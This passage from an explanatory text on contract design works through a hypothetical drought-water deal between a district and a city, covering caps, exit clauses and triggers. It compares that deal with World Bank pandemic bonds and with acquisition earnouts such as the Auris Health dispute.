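Suppose the contract caps deliveries in a severe drought at two-thirds of the original amount, and the water's value falls in proportion. The water delivered is then worth $12 million to the district instead of $18 million, and $17.3 million to the city instead of $26 million. The city would no longer gain at a fee of $2 million, so suppose the fee falls to $1.6 million. The district's worst yearly loss drops from $16 million to $10.4 million, and the expected joint surplus falls from $0.6 million a year to about $0.47 million. But the district's break-even probability only rises from 7.8% to 8.3%, because the district also earns less in good years. The cap therefore does much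 more to prevent ruin than to protect the district from a wrong forecast.

An exit clause lets a party leave once it learns that the forecast was wrong, but the party can also leave when the forecast was right and it now expects to lose money. Suppose a dry autumn raises the chance of a severe drought next year to 30%. The district now expects to lose $4 million and the city to gain $6.6 million, so a district that can leave at short notice will do so, destroying an expected surplus of $2.6 million. Knowing this, the city would pay little for the contract. A notice period of a year or two makes the district decide before it can see the next drought coming. The price of leaving also matters. Ille Papier could leave its swap early only by paying €566,850.

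The right to renegotiate could instead depend on an event that would be surprising if the forecast were correct. For example, a clause could reopen the fee after a second severe drought within ten years. If years are independent, the chance of this is about 9% on the mediator's forecast and 26% if the yearly chance of severe drought is really 10%. By then, however, the city may depend on the water, and the district could demand far more than the new evidence justifies.

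The district could guard against an untested proposer by starting small, but a short trial would teach it very little about severe droughts. It might commit a quarter of the water for three years, giving up about $0.45 million a year in expected surplus. It would learn whether the city pays on time and perhaps what a moderate drought costs its farms. But the chance of seeing no severe drought in three years is 86% if they come in 5% of years and 73% if they come in 10%, so a trial without one is almost no evidence for the mediator's figure.

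All these clauses need a *trigger*, a measurement that decides when they apply. A good trigger is easy for outsiders to verify, hard for either party to influence, and closely tied to the losses that matter. These aims often conflict, as they do in pandemic bonds and company acquisitions.

#### Pandemic bonds

In 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank arranged $425 million of cover against outbreaks in poor countries, with $320 million in bonds and $105 million in swaps. The bond investors paid in their money at the start, so the cover didn't depend on an insurer's solvency. They would lose some or all of that money if an outbreak met certain conditions. In return, they earned about 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on the safer $225 million of bonds and about 11 points above it on the riskier $95 million. Together, these premiums came to roughly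 $25 million a year.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because their terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, criticized the design in a 2019 *Nature* article, "Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola".

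Covid-19 triggered the bonds only in mid-April 2020, when it had already killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. The terms ruled out any payment in the first 12 weeks and required cases to be growing fast enough in the eligible countries. The cover paid about $196 million, less than half the maximum. Later that year, the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

In the bonds' defence, the investors paid what the contract required without a long dispute. Looser conditions would have led to more payments, so investors would have charged more. Still, a buyer who compared only the size of the cover and its price would have missed the requirement of 20 deaths in a second country. If the district's crops die after 40 days of low water, it could make the same mistake by buying cover that pays only when the reservoir stays below a certain level for 90 days.

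#### Earnouts

When a buyer and a seller disagree about a company's prospects, the buyer often pays part of the price later, and only if the company meets agreed targets. This part, called an *earnout*, puts the risk of an optimistic forecast on the seller who made it, much as drought cover would put the risk of a low forecast on the mediator.

SRS Acquiom, a company that administers payments after acquisitions, reported in 2023 that sellers outside the life sciences had received about 21 cents of each possible earnout dollar. This suggests that a buyer who had paid the full amount upfront would usually have overpaid. The low figure doesn't show that buyers cheated, since earnouts often include targets that neither side thought likely to be met.

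The weakness of earnouts is that the buyer runs the company while the seller's payment depends on its results. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots met regulatory and sales milestones. Johnson & Johnson promised to put serious effort into reaching them, then made Auris's main robot compete with one of its own and combined the two programmes. In 2024, a Delaware court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion, and Johnson & Johnson appealed.

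A buyer can also miss the targets without bad intent. Airborne Health, which sold a cold remedy, bought the maker of a children's soap called Squid Soap for $1 million and an earnout of up to $26.5 million. Lawsuits over the cold remedy then damaged Airborne's business, and the seller never received the earnout. The judge who dismissed the seller's case in 2009 wrote that an earnout often turns a disagreement over price into later litigation over the outcome.

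Rainfall is a better basis for payment than a company's sales, because no party to the water deal controls it. Reservoir levels are less safe. If the city also draws from the reservoir, it can pump more in a dry spring and push the level low enough that the district has to deliver. The contract could prevent this by adding the city's withdrawals back into the measurement.
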